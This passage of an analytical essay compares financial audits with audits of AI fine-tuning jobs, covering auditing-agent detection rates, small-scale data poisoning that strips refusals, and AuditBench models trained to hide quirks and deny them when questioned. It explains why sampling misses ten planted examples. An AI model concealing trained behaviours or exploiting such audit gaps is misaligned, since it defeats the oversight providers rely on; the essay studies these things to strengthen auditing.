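Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 100 audits as if they covered 100 different jobs, when they covered only five. Auditing the same job 20 times mostly shows how consistent the agent is on that job. If all 20 audits of a job always agreed, the experiment would contain five observations, and five clean results would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 52%. The agent was less consistent than that, so the real uncertainty lies between these two cases. The detection rate's interval, roughly 48%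 to 64% if the audits are independent, is also too narrow because those audits cover only eight attacks.

A provider's real false positive rate could be lower. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult harmless jobs, and the jobs a provider usually runs, such as training a model to format documents consistently, should look less suspicious than a dataset full of insecure code.

But 56.2% is also the best of nine results at that false positive rate, and Egler and colleagues set the threshold using the same audits they used to measure performance. Removing the Python tool cuts the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but writing code is unlikely to make the agent 13 times better at detection. At a 5% false positive rate, the detection rates with and without the tool differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the larger gap probably comes from a few audits of harmless fine-tuning jobs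 that received very high scores.

The 5% column is steadier, with all five combinations that include reading, querying and at least one more tool falling between 51% and 60%. The agent therefore catches roughly half to three-fifths of these attacks if the provider accepts about one false alarm for every 20 audits of harmless but difficult jobs. How burdensome those false alarms would be depends on how rare harmful jobs are.

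### Auditors since 2025

Egler and colleagues ran the test with Claude Sonnet 4, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even then. They chose it over Claude Opus 4 because Opus had stricter safeguards and refused to engage with coded text or material about weapons of mass destruction. They also tried two other models with the dataset viewer and the query tool. OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with Sonnet's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave the harmless jobs suitably low scores but could not elicit harmful behaviour from the harmful ones.

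Much stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with one of them. An exact rerun is becoming impossible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for the GPT-3.5 version behind one of the harmful jobs and 11 December 2026 for o3.

Indirect evidence suggests that a current model would do better on the same attacks. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that recent models reliably flag several older attacks just by reading the data, including both instruction-based attacks that Egler and colleagues used, but that nearly all of these models miss a newer attack. The 56.2% figure is therefore probably too low for a 2026 auditor facing 2025 attacks, and it is of little use for predicting how well that auditor would detect attacks from 2026.

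Other researchers have examined the fine-tuned model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Work listed on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used probes, simple classifiers that read this activity. The probes detected cipher attacks with over 99% accuracy, including ciphers that were not in their training data. This is a much narrower task than the one Egler and colleagues set, because the probes look for one known family of attack. *CANARY* (2026) also reads internal activity, on the theory that harmful training leaves traces there before the model's answers change. Detecting those traces would help most when only a few per cent of a dataset's examples are harmful.

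In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They took hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single set of add-on weights that made them all report their behaviours when asked. An auditor can attach these weights to a new fine-tuned version and question it. The method suits hosted jobs well because a provider would need to train the add-on only once for each original model.

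Shenoy and colleagues tested the add-on on nine models with cipher attacks. For each model, a summariser turned the answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine. The method identified the loss of refusals, but its guesses never mentioned a cipher.

That result is almost identical to 56.2% only by coincidence. The method had five guesses at each of the nine models, and all nine were harmful, so the test could not measure a false positive rate. In another of their experiments, the add-on reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers from two models that were doing so, and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that were not, which suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem.

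All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activity, and the auditing agent needs an honest dataset. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) needs neither. It queries the original and fine-tuned models and compares the probabilities they assign to each next word or word fragment, looking for a task on which someone has planted biased content. This could help an auditor check a submitted model, but the auditor still needs the true original model. The method also assumes that the affected task is on a list the auditor prepared in advance.

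### What providers run now

The public documentation of OpenAI and Microsoft describes automatic checks and mentions no auditing agent. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* adds that the service records only whether a model is deployable. That protects customers' privacy, but this record is little help to anyone who later wants to find out why a harmful model passed.

Automatic checks can be inconsistent too. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed the safety checks. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it also failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

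Other companies still host fine-tuning jobs despite OpenAI's withdrawal. After the announcement, the software company Tessl (2026) noted that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models, had become generally available. Tinker belongs to Thinking Machines, which employs Schulman, one of the three people behind the auditing agent.

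### Why the fraud figures are not comparable

The agent's 56.2% looks impressive beside the estimated one-third of frauds that come to light at large US companies, and even more so beside the 10.5% of exposed frauds that auditors found first. But these figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56.2% | Audits in which the agent scored a harmful job 9 or 10 | 160 audits of eight planted attacks | 1% |
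| 33% | Frauds that anyone exposed | All frauds at large US companies, an estimated total | Unknown |
| 10.5% | Frauds that auditors exposed first | 152 alleged frauds exposed by outsiders or employees | Unknown |

The 10.5% figure is a share of discoveries, so it depends on how many discoveries others make. In the fine-tuning experiment, the agent's share was 100% because no one else was checking. If a provider also monitored finished models and caught many that the agent had passed, the agent's share would fall while its detection rate stayed the same.

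The one-third figure is closer to a detection rate, but it counts discoveries by anyone, often long after the event, whereas the agent worked alone and before anyone could use the model. An equivalent figure for fine-tuning would also count the harmful jobs that users, researchers or the police exposed later.

By a rough estimate, auditors publicly expose 3.5% of frauds. This seems the closest comparison for the agent's detection rate, but it excludes frauds stopped before publication, and the agent can succeed only by stopping a model before release.

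The detection rate also depends on the mix of cases. Managers choose which frauds to commit, and presumably prefer the ones they expect to get away with. Egler and colleagues gave each of their eight attacks equal weight. An agent that catches 90% of easy attacks and 10% of hard ones has a detection rate of 50% if the two are equally common, but only 18% if attackers choose the hard kind nine times out of ten.

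The fraud studies also have no false positive rate. An auditor who accused every client of fraud would have a detection rate of 100%, so judging a detection rate requires knowing how many honest companies the auditor would wrongly accuse. For a fair comparison, accounting firms would have to audit a set of company files without knowing which ones contained planted frauds, in an experiment like the one on fine-tuning.

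## Evidence supplied by the party under audit

Most of the evidence in a financial audit comes through the company's own managers, who supply the records, explain anything that looks odd and sign the representation letter. If they are committing fraud, all of this is suspect. A fine-tuning auditor has much the same problem with a submitted model, and a lesser version of it with a hosted job.

### The letter and its limits

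Managers address the representation letter to the auditor and date it as close as possible to the audit opinion. Besides the general confirmations, they usually include specific ones, such as that they have disclosed every known lawsuit or that they regard any uncorrected errors as immaterial. They may also state their intentions, which nobody outside the company can observe but which can affect the accounts. Some accounting rules, for example, value an investment differently depending on whether the company plans to sell it.

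Management's representation letter is never sufficient evidence by itself, and under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, the auditor may not do less testing because managers have signed it. Anyone willing to falsify the accounts will also sign a false letter, so a signature doesn't help the auditor tell honest managers from dishonest ones. A refusal to sign is informative, and a signed letter makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody asked them, but neither helps much against a determined liar.

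Management's word can replace other evidence without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an auditor notices that sales jumped in December and asks the finance director why. The director answers that a large customer brought its order forward. The answer is specific and plausible, and it accounts for the increase. The auditor should now get the order and the delivery record, preferably from the customer, but that takes days and may annoy the client. Instead the auditor writes the explanation in the working papers, where it looks like a resolved question. A few weeks later the finance director confirms in the representation letter that all sales are genuine, so both pieces of evidence in the file about the December sales come from the same person.

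Some real audits resemble this one. According to the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), PCAOB inspections have found auditors who identified a risk of fraud and responded to it only by making inquiries.

### What went wrong in audits that the SEC punished

Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal (2013), four accounting professors, counted such failings in SEC fraud investigations from 1998 to 2010. They found 87 cases in which the regulator had imposed sanctions on an outside auditor. In six of these, the auditor had prepared the accounts or had done no meaningful work at all, so the professors analysed the other 81. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* gives the five most common allegations as percentages, from which the number of cases follows:

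| Alleged failing | Share of the 81 cases | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little competent evidence | 73% | 59 |
| Lack of due professional care | 67% | 54 |
| Too little professional scepticism | 60% | 49 |
| Inadequate evidence on management's representations | 54% | 44 |
| Wrong audit opinion | 47% | 38 |

The failings overlap heavily. In 42 cases the SEC alleged all of the first three. National and smaller accounting firms had much the same failings, and the same four topped the list for both.

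The first row is less informative than it looks. An auditor who missed a large fraud almost by definition lacked the evidence that would have exposed it, so an investigator looking back will nearly always find a gap. The fourth row is more useful because it shows how the gap arose. In just over half the cases, the SEC alleged that the auditor had not properly checked a claim made by managers.

The median company in these cases had assets and revenue of less than $40 million, so the cases aren't typical of large companies. All 81 audits also failed badly enough for the SEC to act. Without a matching set of successful audits, nobody can tell how often auditors rely in the same way on managers who are honest.

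An earlier study of 45 SEC cases from 1987 to 1997, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, also found that auditors had failed to gather sufficient evidence in most cases (80%). *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) coded the allegations against auditors in 141 SEC releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits, for violations between 1978 and 2016. Insufficient evidence was the most common allegation, appearing in 200 of the 294 cases (68%). Lack of due care appeared in 177 (60%) and lack of independence from the client in 122 (41%).

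Weak scepticism, however, was not among the six most common allegations. The sixth appeared in 106 cases, so weak scepticism can have featured in no more than 36% of cases, far below the 60% that Beasley and colleagues found. The lawsuits can't explain the difference, since Rajgopal and colleagues found that the SEC and private lawyers cited scepticism about equally often. The two teams may have distinguished scepticism from due care differently. Reliance on management's representations was not in the top six either. The studies therefore strongly support the claim that auditors in failed audits had too little evidence, but give weaker support for how often misplaced trust in managers was the reason. Auditors settled most of these cases without admitting anything, so few of the allegations were tested at trial.

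### Asking somebody else

Auditors' standard remedy is to get evidence from a party the managers don't control. In a confirmation, the auditor writes to a bank or customer and asks it to reply directly with the balance it holds or owes.

Confirmations became routine after a scandal in the 1930s at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company whose president had invented much of its inventory and sales. According to the PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, the SEC concluded that the auditor would have found the fraud by regularly inspecting inventories and confirming what customers owed. The auditors replied that the person committing the fraud had also decided the scope of the audit. That was a poor excuse for accepting the arrangement, but managers who set the scope of an audit can steer the auditor away from true documents as well as supply false ones.

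A confirmation works only if management can't interfere with it. The auditor has to find the bank's address independently, send the request without going through the client, and receive the reply directly. If the client supplies the address or forwards the reply, the confirmation is no more independent than any other document from management.

### Wirecard's missing bank balances

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that trustees were holding large sums for it in Asian bank accounts. By the time of its 2019 accounts, the supposed total was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's assets. Its auditor was EY, one of the four largest accounting firms.

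EY, Wirecard's auditor, had to establish whether the company's money existed. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask OCBC directly, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion. A reply sent straight from OCBC to EY could have settled the matter. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee. The trustee may have looked independent because it was a separate firm in another country, but Wirecard had chosen it, and its statements about the balance were reliable only if it was honest.

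Wirecard later said that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. While auditing the 2019 accounts, EY received confirmations that appeared to come from those banks, but in June 2020 the banks said the documents were false. EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard then announced that the €1.9 billion was "highly unlikely" to exist. It filed for insolvency a few days later (Degen, 2026).

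EY's defence was that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, which even a very thorough audit might not uncover. The false Philippine documents partly support this argument. One of the two banks, BDO, blamed a rogue employee, and an auditor who had written to that employee would have received a false answer from a real bank. The argument is much less convincing for the earlier years if the *Financial Times* account is right, because a conspirator inside a Philippine bank could not have stopped OCBC from answering a letter in 2017.

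Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. Thousands of Wirecard shareholders hoped to pursue EY through a model case, in which a court decides the questions that many lawsuits have in common. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court rejected that route, confirming a Bavarian ruling from February 2025. The court reasoned that the model procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the false accounts (Knauth, 2026, *Bundesgerichtshof*). Shareholders can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as auditor, and their lawyers want to resume the suits that had been waiting for the decision, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

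Wirecard's insolvency administrator has had more success. In December 2025 the same court ordered EY to give the administrator access to its audit files for the last four financial years before the collapse, according to Beaver (2025), in *EY Must Release Wirecard Audit Files, Top German Court Says*. Those files should show what EY asked and who answered. The administrator ultimately wants €1.5 billion, heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports. In the US, a judge dismissed investors' claims against EY's German firm in December 2023 for lack of jurisdiction. Both sides later agreed to end the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors End Appeal Against German Ernst & Young Unit*. The criminal trial in Munich concerns Wirecard's former chief executive and two co-defendants, not EY, and the verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

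### What the revised fraud standard changes

Until now, the international fraud standard, ISA 240, has said that auditors may accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The revised version, which takes effect from December 2026, drops that sentence. In the text issued by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, auditors must investigate further if something in the audit leads them to believe a document may not be authentic, or that somebody has changed its terms without telling the auditors. They must also follow up inconsistent answers from managers and other staff, and the partner in charge must make sure the team has enough time and specialised skill to deal with fraud.

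Dropping the sentence removes an explicit permission that an auditor could cite after an audit, but it probably changes little in practice. An auditor must still notice something wrong before the duty to investigate begins, and the standard requires no procedures designed specifically to find forgeries. A forged bank statement that looks right will therefore still pass.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote the international standard, also considered how distrustful an auditor should be. Some people had suggested a "suspicious mindset", in which the auditor starts from doubt instead of neutrality. The board rejected this and kept professional scepticism, although one of its aims was to reinforce that scepticism. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that the board received 89 responses to its draft and that all 16 members voted for the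 final text.

Accounting firms have reasonable arguments against going further. Most clients are honest, auditors aren't trained to detect forgeries, and authenticating every invoice would be enormously expensive. The firms also argue that failures are rare. Beasley and colleagues counted 87 cases in 13 years in which the SEC sanctioned auditors. About 9,500 companies filed accounts with the SEC each year, so that is fewer than one case for every 1,000 annual filings. Cindy Fornelli, who ran the Center for Audit Quality, called it noteworthy that most alleged reporting frauds led to no sanctions against the auditor. The centre represents the audit profession and had paid for the study. But if only about a third of frauds at large companies come to light, and the SEC pursues the auditor in only some of those, the number of failed audits must be much higher than the number of sanctions.

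Regulators reply that auditors often neglect ordinary work. The SEC cites inspections that found auditors doing too little testing of journal entries and failing to consider that revenue might be false, though neither task requires forensic analysis.

On Wirecard's earlier accounts, the regulators have the better argument. A policy of always asking the bank would have worked even if EY trusted its client and could not recognise a forged document. American rules have moved toward such a policy. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the PCAOB's standard AS 2310 requires auditors to confirm cash with whoever holds it, or to see that party's own records directly. A fine-tuning auditor, too, is likely to benefit more from an independent source than from being better at spotting lies.

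### What a developer can still assert about a hosted job

In a hosted fine-tuning job, the provider already has an independent source of evidence because it ran the training itself. A financial auditor in the same position would have direct access to the bank's records.

The developer's purpose is harder to verify. Suppose a developer submits thousands of examples of software with security holes and explains that they are for a university course. The agent can confirm that the software is insecure and measure how the trained model behaves, but testing cannot show whether the course exists. Auditors would call the developer's explanation a representation.

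The agent that Egler and colleagues built received no such explanations, so it couldn't be misled by a false one or helped by a true one. Some of the harmless jobs in their experiment scored as high as harmful ones, and a provider with many such false alarms would have good reason to ask developers what their models are for. The SEC cases suggest that a neat explanation for a worrying finding may then end the inquiry, especially if the agent is under pressure to clear jobs quickly.

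A provider could guard against this by having the agent commit to a score before it sees the explanation. The agent could then lower the score only with evidence from someone other than the party under audit, such as a reply from the university to a message sent to its published address. Nobody seems to have tested whether scoring first makes auditing agents more accurate, but a provider could easily run an experiment by auditing the same jobs with no explanation, a true one and a false one, and comparing the scores.

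The developer's purpose shouldn't matter much if a model gives detailed help with a serious crime to anybody who asks, because good intentions won't stop users from misusing it. Purpose matters more when access is narrow, as with a model that only a company's own security staff can reach. But the claim that access is narrow is also a representation by the developer, unless the provider controls who can log in.

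Some datasets contain similar claims, such as the teaching purposes people stated in the experiment's educational software job. The model was trained on those sentences, and they may have affected what it learned, but they are not evidence about who will use the model.

### A submitted dataset as a representation

When the developer has trained the model elsewhere, supplying a dataset amounts to claiming that these examples, and no others, produced the weights. An auditor who reads the dataset carefully and finds nothing wrong has still not verified that claim, and is in the same position as EY with its screenshots.

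Computer scientists have been working on ways to check claims like this. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out what they call proof of training data, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The developer keeps a record of the training, with the data in the order used, the settings, and snapshots of the weights at intervals. The verifier can then repeat part of the work. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two successive snapshots and D is the data that the developer says came between them, the verifier trains θ₁ on D and checks that

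distance(result of training θ₁ on D, θ₂) ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance for differences between computers. If the developer secretly used other data, the result should land somewhere else.

The developer might also try many random starting points or orderings and report whichever one supports a false account. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the computer's seemingly random choices.

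Repeating a large training run is expensive, so the verifier can also use a cheaper test that needs no training. A model temporarily becomes better at predicting examples it has just seen. At each snapshot, the verifier can check whether the model does unusually well on the examples it supposedly saw most recently. If it doesn't, the developer probably never used them. The test is good at catching padding, where a developer claims to have trained on a large harmless dataset but used only part of it. It is less useful for catching omissions, which matter more here, because the verifier can't test the model on harmful examples the developer left out of the file.

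Repeating random parts of the training is also unlikely to reveal a small omission. If a developer adds undisclosed harmful data in one of 100 segments and the verifier repeats ten of them, the verifier has a 10% chance of including that segment. Ten harmful examples have been enough to override many of a model's safeguards, so changing one segment could be enough to do the same.

Fine-tuning jobs are small compared with training a model from scratch. The average job in the experiment by Egler and colleagues cost $120, so an auditor can repeat the entire job instead of sampling. The auditor would download the original model from the company that published it, so it would not have to trust the developer about the starting point. It would then train that model on the submitted dataset and compare the results. A full repeat costs far more than an ordinary audit, but it is probably the closest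 thing to a bank confirmation that a submitted model allows.

The weak point is ε, the allowed mismatch between the original training run and the auditor's repeat. Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and the differences accumulate over thousands of training steps, so even an honest repeat may not match exactly. But if ε is generous, a dishonest developer can hide a small change within it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for this allowance. The developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and logs the rounding decisions that were close enough to go either way. The auditor then repeats the training, using the log to round the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, including fine-tuning runs. Their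 largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, about 1/600 as many as Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model. The developer also has to cooperate from the beginning, since nobody can produce the log afterwards.

Another line of research would let a developer prove facts about the training without revealing the data, which might suit a hospital that trains on patient records. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a method that takes about 15 minutes to produce the proof for one training step of a model with 10 million weights, which is much too slow for a language model. A fine-tuning auditor also usually wants to read the data, so a proof that hides the data would meet only part of the auditor's needs.

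Researchers have also fooled some earlier schemes for proving how a model was trained, so an auditor shouldn't treat a passed check as conclusive unless the check repeated the whole training job.

Even a perfect match shows only which data produced the weights. The auditor still has to judge whether those data are harmful, and the developer could deploy different weights after the audit. An auditor that controls deployment can prevent that substitution, because repeating the full training run gives it its own copy of the model to approve in place of the developer's. But the provider has then in effect hosted the training job, and it might reasonably have insisted on doing so from the start.

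### Asking the model

An auditor can also question the fine-tuned model about itself. This resembles an inquiry of management in that the developer has had the chance to shape the answers.

*AuditBench* shows how easily a developer could train a model to conceal a behaviour. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations that displayed it, and others from invented documents that described it. All 56 were then trained not to admit the behaviour when asked.

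Before that second step, the models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51% of questions, and those taught from conversations to about 9%. The more effective of two methods for suppressing confessions lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that innocent models never confess to one. If guilty models confess 51% of the time, a single denial lowers the probability to

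(0.10 × 0.49) / (0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90) ≈ 5.2%

If the developer has trained the model not to confess, and it confesses 2% of the time, the same denial lowers the probability only to 9.8%. The denial then provides about as little evidence as a signature on a representation letter, because a dishonest party would supply either one.

Nobody had yet trained the models behind the 9% figure to hide anything, but they still denied the behaviour most of the time. A chief executive who has invented €1.9 billion knows the money doesn't exist, but a model may be unable to report its own behaviour. A model's false denial therefore need not involve concealment.

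Observing what the models did worked better than asking them about it. *AuditBench* tested an agent that investigated each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, at least one guess was right in about 37% of attempts. With the best tools, which use another model to write a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers, the rate exceeded 50%. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

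Conversation was enough to find behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but it often failed to find those that depend on context. One model always gave Anthropic researchers positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent discovered this by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Since the model had learned from conversations with Anthropic researchers, it produced messages in which the user claimed to be one. When the agent sent those messages back as prompts, the model responded with lavish praise. An accountant might similarly find an undisclosed subsidiary by noticing its name on an invoice that the managers had supplied for another purpose.

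In another case, the agent never identified a model that subtly argued against AI regulation until it received a tool for reading the model's internal activity. The tool listed the concepts most active in the model as the model answered 50 generic prompts. Several concerned AI governance, and from these the agent learned what to ask about. But the agent often failed to use the real evidence that such tools found. It pursued false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an incidental quirk.

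An auditor who holds the weights can also change how the model answers, which has no equivalent in accounting. The add-on weights that Shenoy and colleagues trained make a model more likely to report what it has learned, whatever the developer taught it to say. They also produced some false reports, so an auditor would still have to prompt the model and check whether it does what it described.

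## Sampling, materiality and small amounts of harmful data

Even when every record is genuine and available, an auditor has to decide how many to read. A large company can post millions of journal entries a year, and a fine-tuning dataset can contain tens of thousands of examples. Financial auditors usually examine a sample, and they set its size by how much risk they will accept and how much misstatement they can tolerate. Sampling is much better at catching careless mistakes than fraud, and it is even less suited to catching harmful examples in fine-tuning data.

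### From audit risk to sample size

Auditors start from the audit risk model, which multiplies inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to give audit risk. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the higher an auditor rates the risk that the accounts are wrong, the lower detection risk has to be. An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into two parts:

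detection risk = AP × TD

AP is the risk that broad checks, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss a misstatement. TD is the risk that the auditor's later test of individual items also misses it.

Suppose a company earns $15 million before tax, and its customers owe it $10 million. The auditor sets materiality for the financial statements as a whole, often at about 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is $750,000. Smaller misstatements in several accounts could add up to that amount, so the auditor tolerates less in any single account. For the money that customers owe, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement of $500,000, or 5% of the balance.

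The auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 100%, and expects the company's controls to stop half of all misstatements this large. The broad checks should catch half of the rest. That leaves

TD = 0.05 / (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.20

so the test of individual invoices may miss a $500,000 overstatement one time in five.

To run the test, the auditor picks dollars at random from the $10 million and checks the invoice that each one belongs to. If 5% of the dollars are fictitious, the chance that n picks all miss them is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.20 when n is 32. In practice auditors use a shortcut:

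sample size = risk factor × balance / tolerable misstatement

Thomson Reuters' *Risk factor*, a help page for audit software, gives factors from 3.0, for a 5% risk of missing the misstatement, down to 0.9 for a 40% risk. The factor for 20% is 1.6, and 1.6 × 10,000,000 / 500,000 is again 32. Less reliance on other evidence, or a lower tolerable misstatement, makes the sample larger:

| Auditor's position | TD | Tolerable misstatement | Sample |
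| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 20% | $500,000 | 32 |
| No reliance on controls or broad checks | 5% | $500,000 | 60 |
| Half the tolerable misstatement | 20% | $250,000 | 64 |
| Both changes | 5% | $250,000 | 120 |

This calculation does not use the total number of invoices. Under AS 2315, that number has virtually no effect on the sample size unless it is very small, so a sample of 60 works as well for 10 million invoices as for 10,000.

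Multiplying the risks assumes that they are independent. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that many critics think the risks depend on one another, which can bias the result. In a fraud, a finance director who overrides the controls may also forge the documents that the auditor will test, so control risk and detection risk rise together. If both reach 100%, so does audit risk in this example, whatever the auditor planned. Managers can also guess what the auditor will test and put a false entry elsewhere.

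### Scattered errors and planted entries

Sampling works for errors because a careless person tends to make them throughout the records. If a billing clerk gets 5% of invoices wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one mistake about 95% of the time. The auditor can also use the sample to estimate the total error. In an example from AS 2315, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. That is one item in 20, so the estimated overstatement for all 1,000 is $60,000.

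Suppose a finance director has posted five false entries among 100,000. A random sample of 60 has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. If the auditor did draw one, they would estimate about 1,700 false entries in total by scaling up from the sample.

Sampling dollars instead of entries helps a great deal, because a false entry's chance of selection is then proportional to its size. The auditor is about equally likely to find $500,000 of fictitious invoices whether the fraudster splits it into five or 500. AS 2315 also expects auditors to examine individually any item that could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. A large fictitious sale is therefore quite likely to be examined if it is in the account being tested.

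Many frauds lie outside the records that auditors sample. Sampling recorded debts can't reveal a debt that the company left out. Testing only entries above a certain size can also exclude false entries that a random sample would have reached. The Journal of Accountancy describes a company where the conspirators calculated the gap between actual and desired earnings each quarter and filled it with fictitious journal entries. The auditors tested entries above $5,000, so the conspirators split the total into about half a million smaller entries a year. Together, these could add up to as much as $2.5 billion. The auditors' threshold was sensible for individual entries, since a single $5,000 error could not matter to a large company.

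An auditor can also examine a false entry and accept it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item. The appendix to AS 2315 assumes that the risk is negligible, which is reasonable for a wrong total but not for a good forgery. If an auditor has an 80% chance of drawing a fictitious invoice and a 30% chance of then recognising that the delivery note behind it is forged, the chance of finding the fraud is 24%. The fraud standard issued by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants therefore requires auditors to recognise that procedures good at detecting error may not detect fraud.

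### Testing every entry

Software can now check every journal entry, which removes the risk of an unlucky sample. KPMG's software, for example, scores millions of entries and flags the unusual ones, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms approve such tools. According to its *Thematic Review* (2025), firms have routinely used data analytics on journal entries for several years and have begun to add machine learning.

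It is unclear whether any of this helps auditors find more fraud. The FRC found that none of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, and that their monitoring consisted mostly of counting how many teams used them. American audit firms that hired more AI specialists during the 2010s had slightly fewer clients that later restated their accounts, but this is weak evidence about journal testing, and not every restatement involves fraud.

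One reason for doubt is the number of entries the software flags. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2024) note that the usual tests, which look for known warning signs, often produce very long lists. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that check transactions throughout the year, where long lists can leave internal auditors unsure what to investigate. If software flags 0.5% of two million entries, the auditor has 10,000 to follow up and will probably investigate only some of them, which means sampling again, though from a more promising set.

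Better software may shorten the lists. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on artificial ledgers and on real, anonymised ones. The models consistently did better than rule-based tests and older machine learning. However, they were tested on detecting anomalies, and a competent fraudster tries to make false entries look normal.

The best argument for testing everything is that some patterns are visible only across many entries. In many naturally occurring sets of figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented figures often don't follow it. The Journal of Accountancy article included a simulation in which a test based on this law could have exposed a fraud made up of entries below the threshold. The author designed the simulation with that kind of fraud in mind, so it shows only that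 the evidence can exist. An auditor who didn't know what kind of fraud to expect might not have looked for it.

### Ten examples in a thousand

One of the harmful jobs in the experiment by Egler and colleagues poses the sampling problem in its purest form. They took ten examples from one of their other attacks and mixed them with 990 ordinary ones. The agent's dataset viewer returns one example per request, and an audit lasts only 20 to 24 turns, some of which go on questioning the models. Reading 20 examples is therefore generous. If the agent chooses them at random, the chance that all 20 are harmless is

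990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 971/981 ≈ 0.82

which leaves an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful example. The chance is 40% with 50 examples and 65% with 100, and it takes about 260 to reach 95%. This fits the tables that accountants use. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accountancy institute, an auditor needs 300 clean items to conclude that fewer than 1% are bad. The fine-tuning figure is a little lower because the file contains only 1,000 examples.

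Reading 260 examples one at a time would make an average audit more than ten times longer and, at the same cost per turn, raise its cost from $1 to at least $11. Running ten separate audits, as Egler and colleagues also tried, helps nearly as much. If each agent reads its own random 20 examples, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them sees a harmful example. However, agents built on the same model may well choose the same lines, and an agent that mostly reads the beginning of a file is not sampling at random.

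The problem gets worse with larger datasets, because the harm depends more on the number of harmful examples than on their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and harmless data. The harmful examples taught a model to stop refusing when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of harmful examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

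If ten harmful examples do the same damage in a file of any size, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Examples in the dataset | Chance that 20 random ones include a harmful one | Number to read for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | about 260 |
| 10,000 | 2% | about 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | about 26,000 |

An accountant's sample does not grow with the size of the company, because materiality does. In a company ten times larger, a misstatement can be ten times larger before it is material, so the auditor is still looking for the same share of the total. In fine-tuning, the auditor is looking for a fixed number of harmful examples and has to read about a quarter of the file, however long it is, so the sample grows with the file.

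### A cheaper model that reads everything

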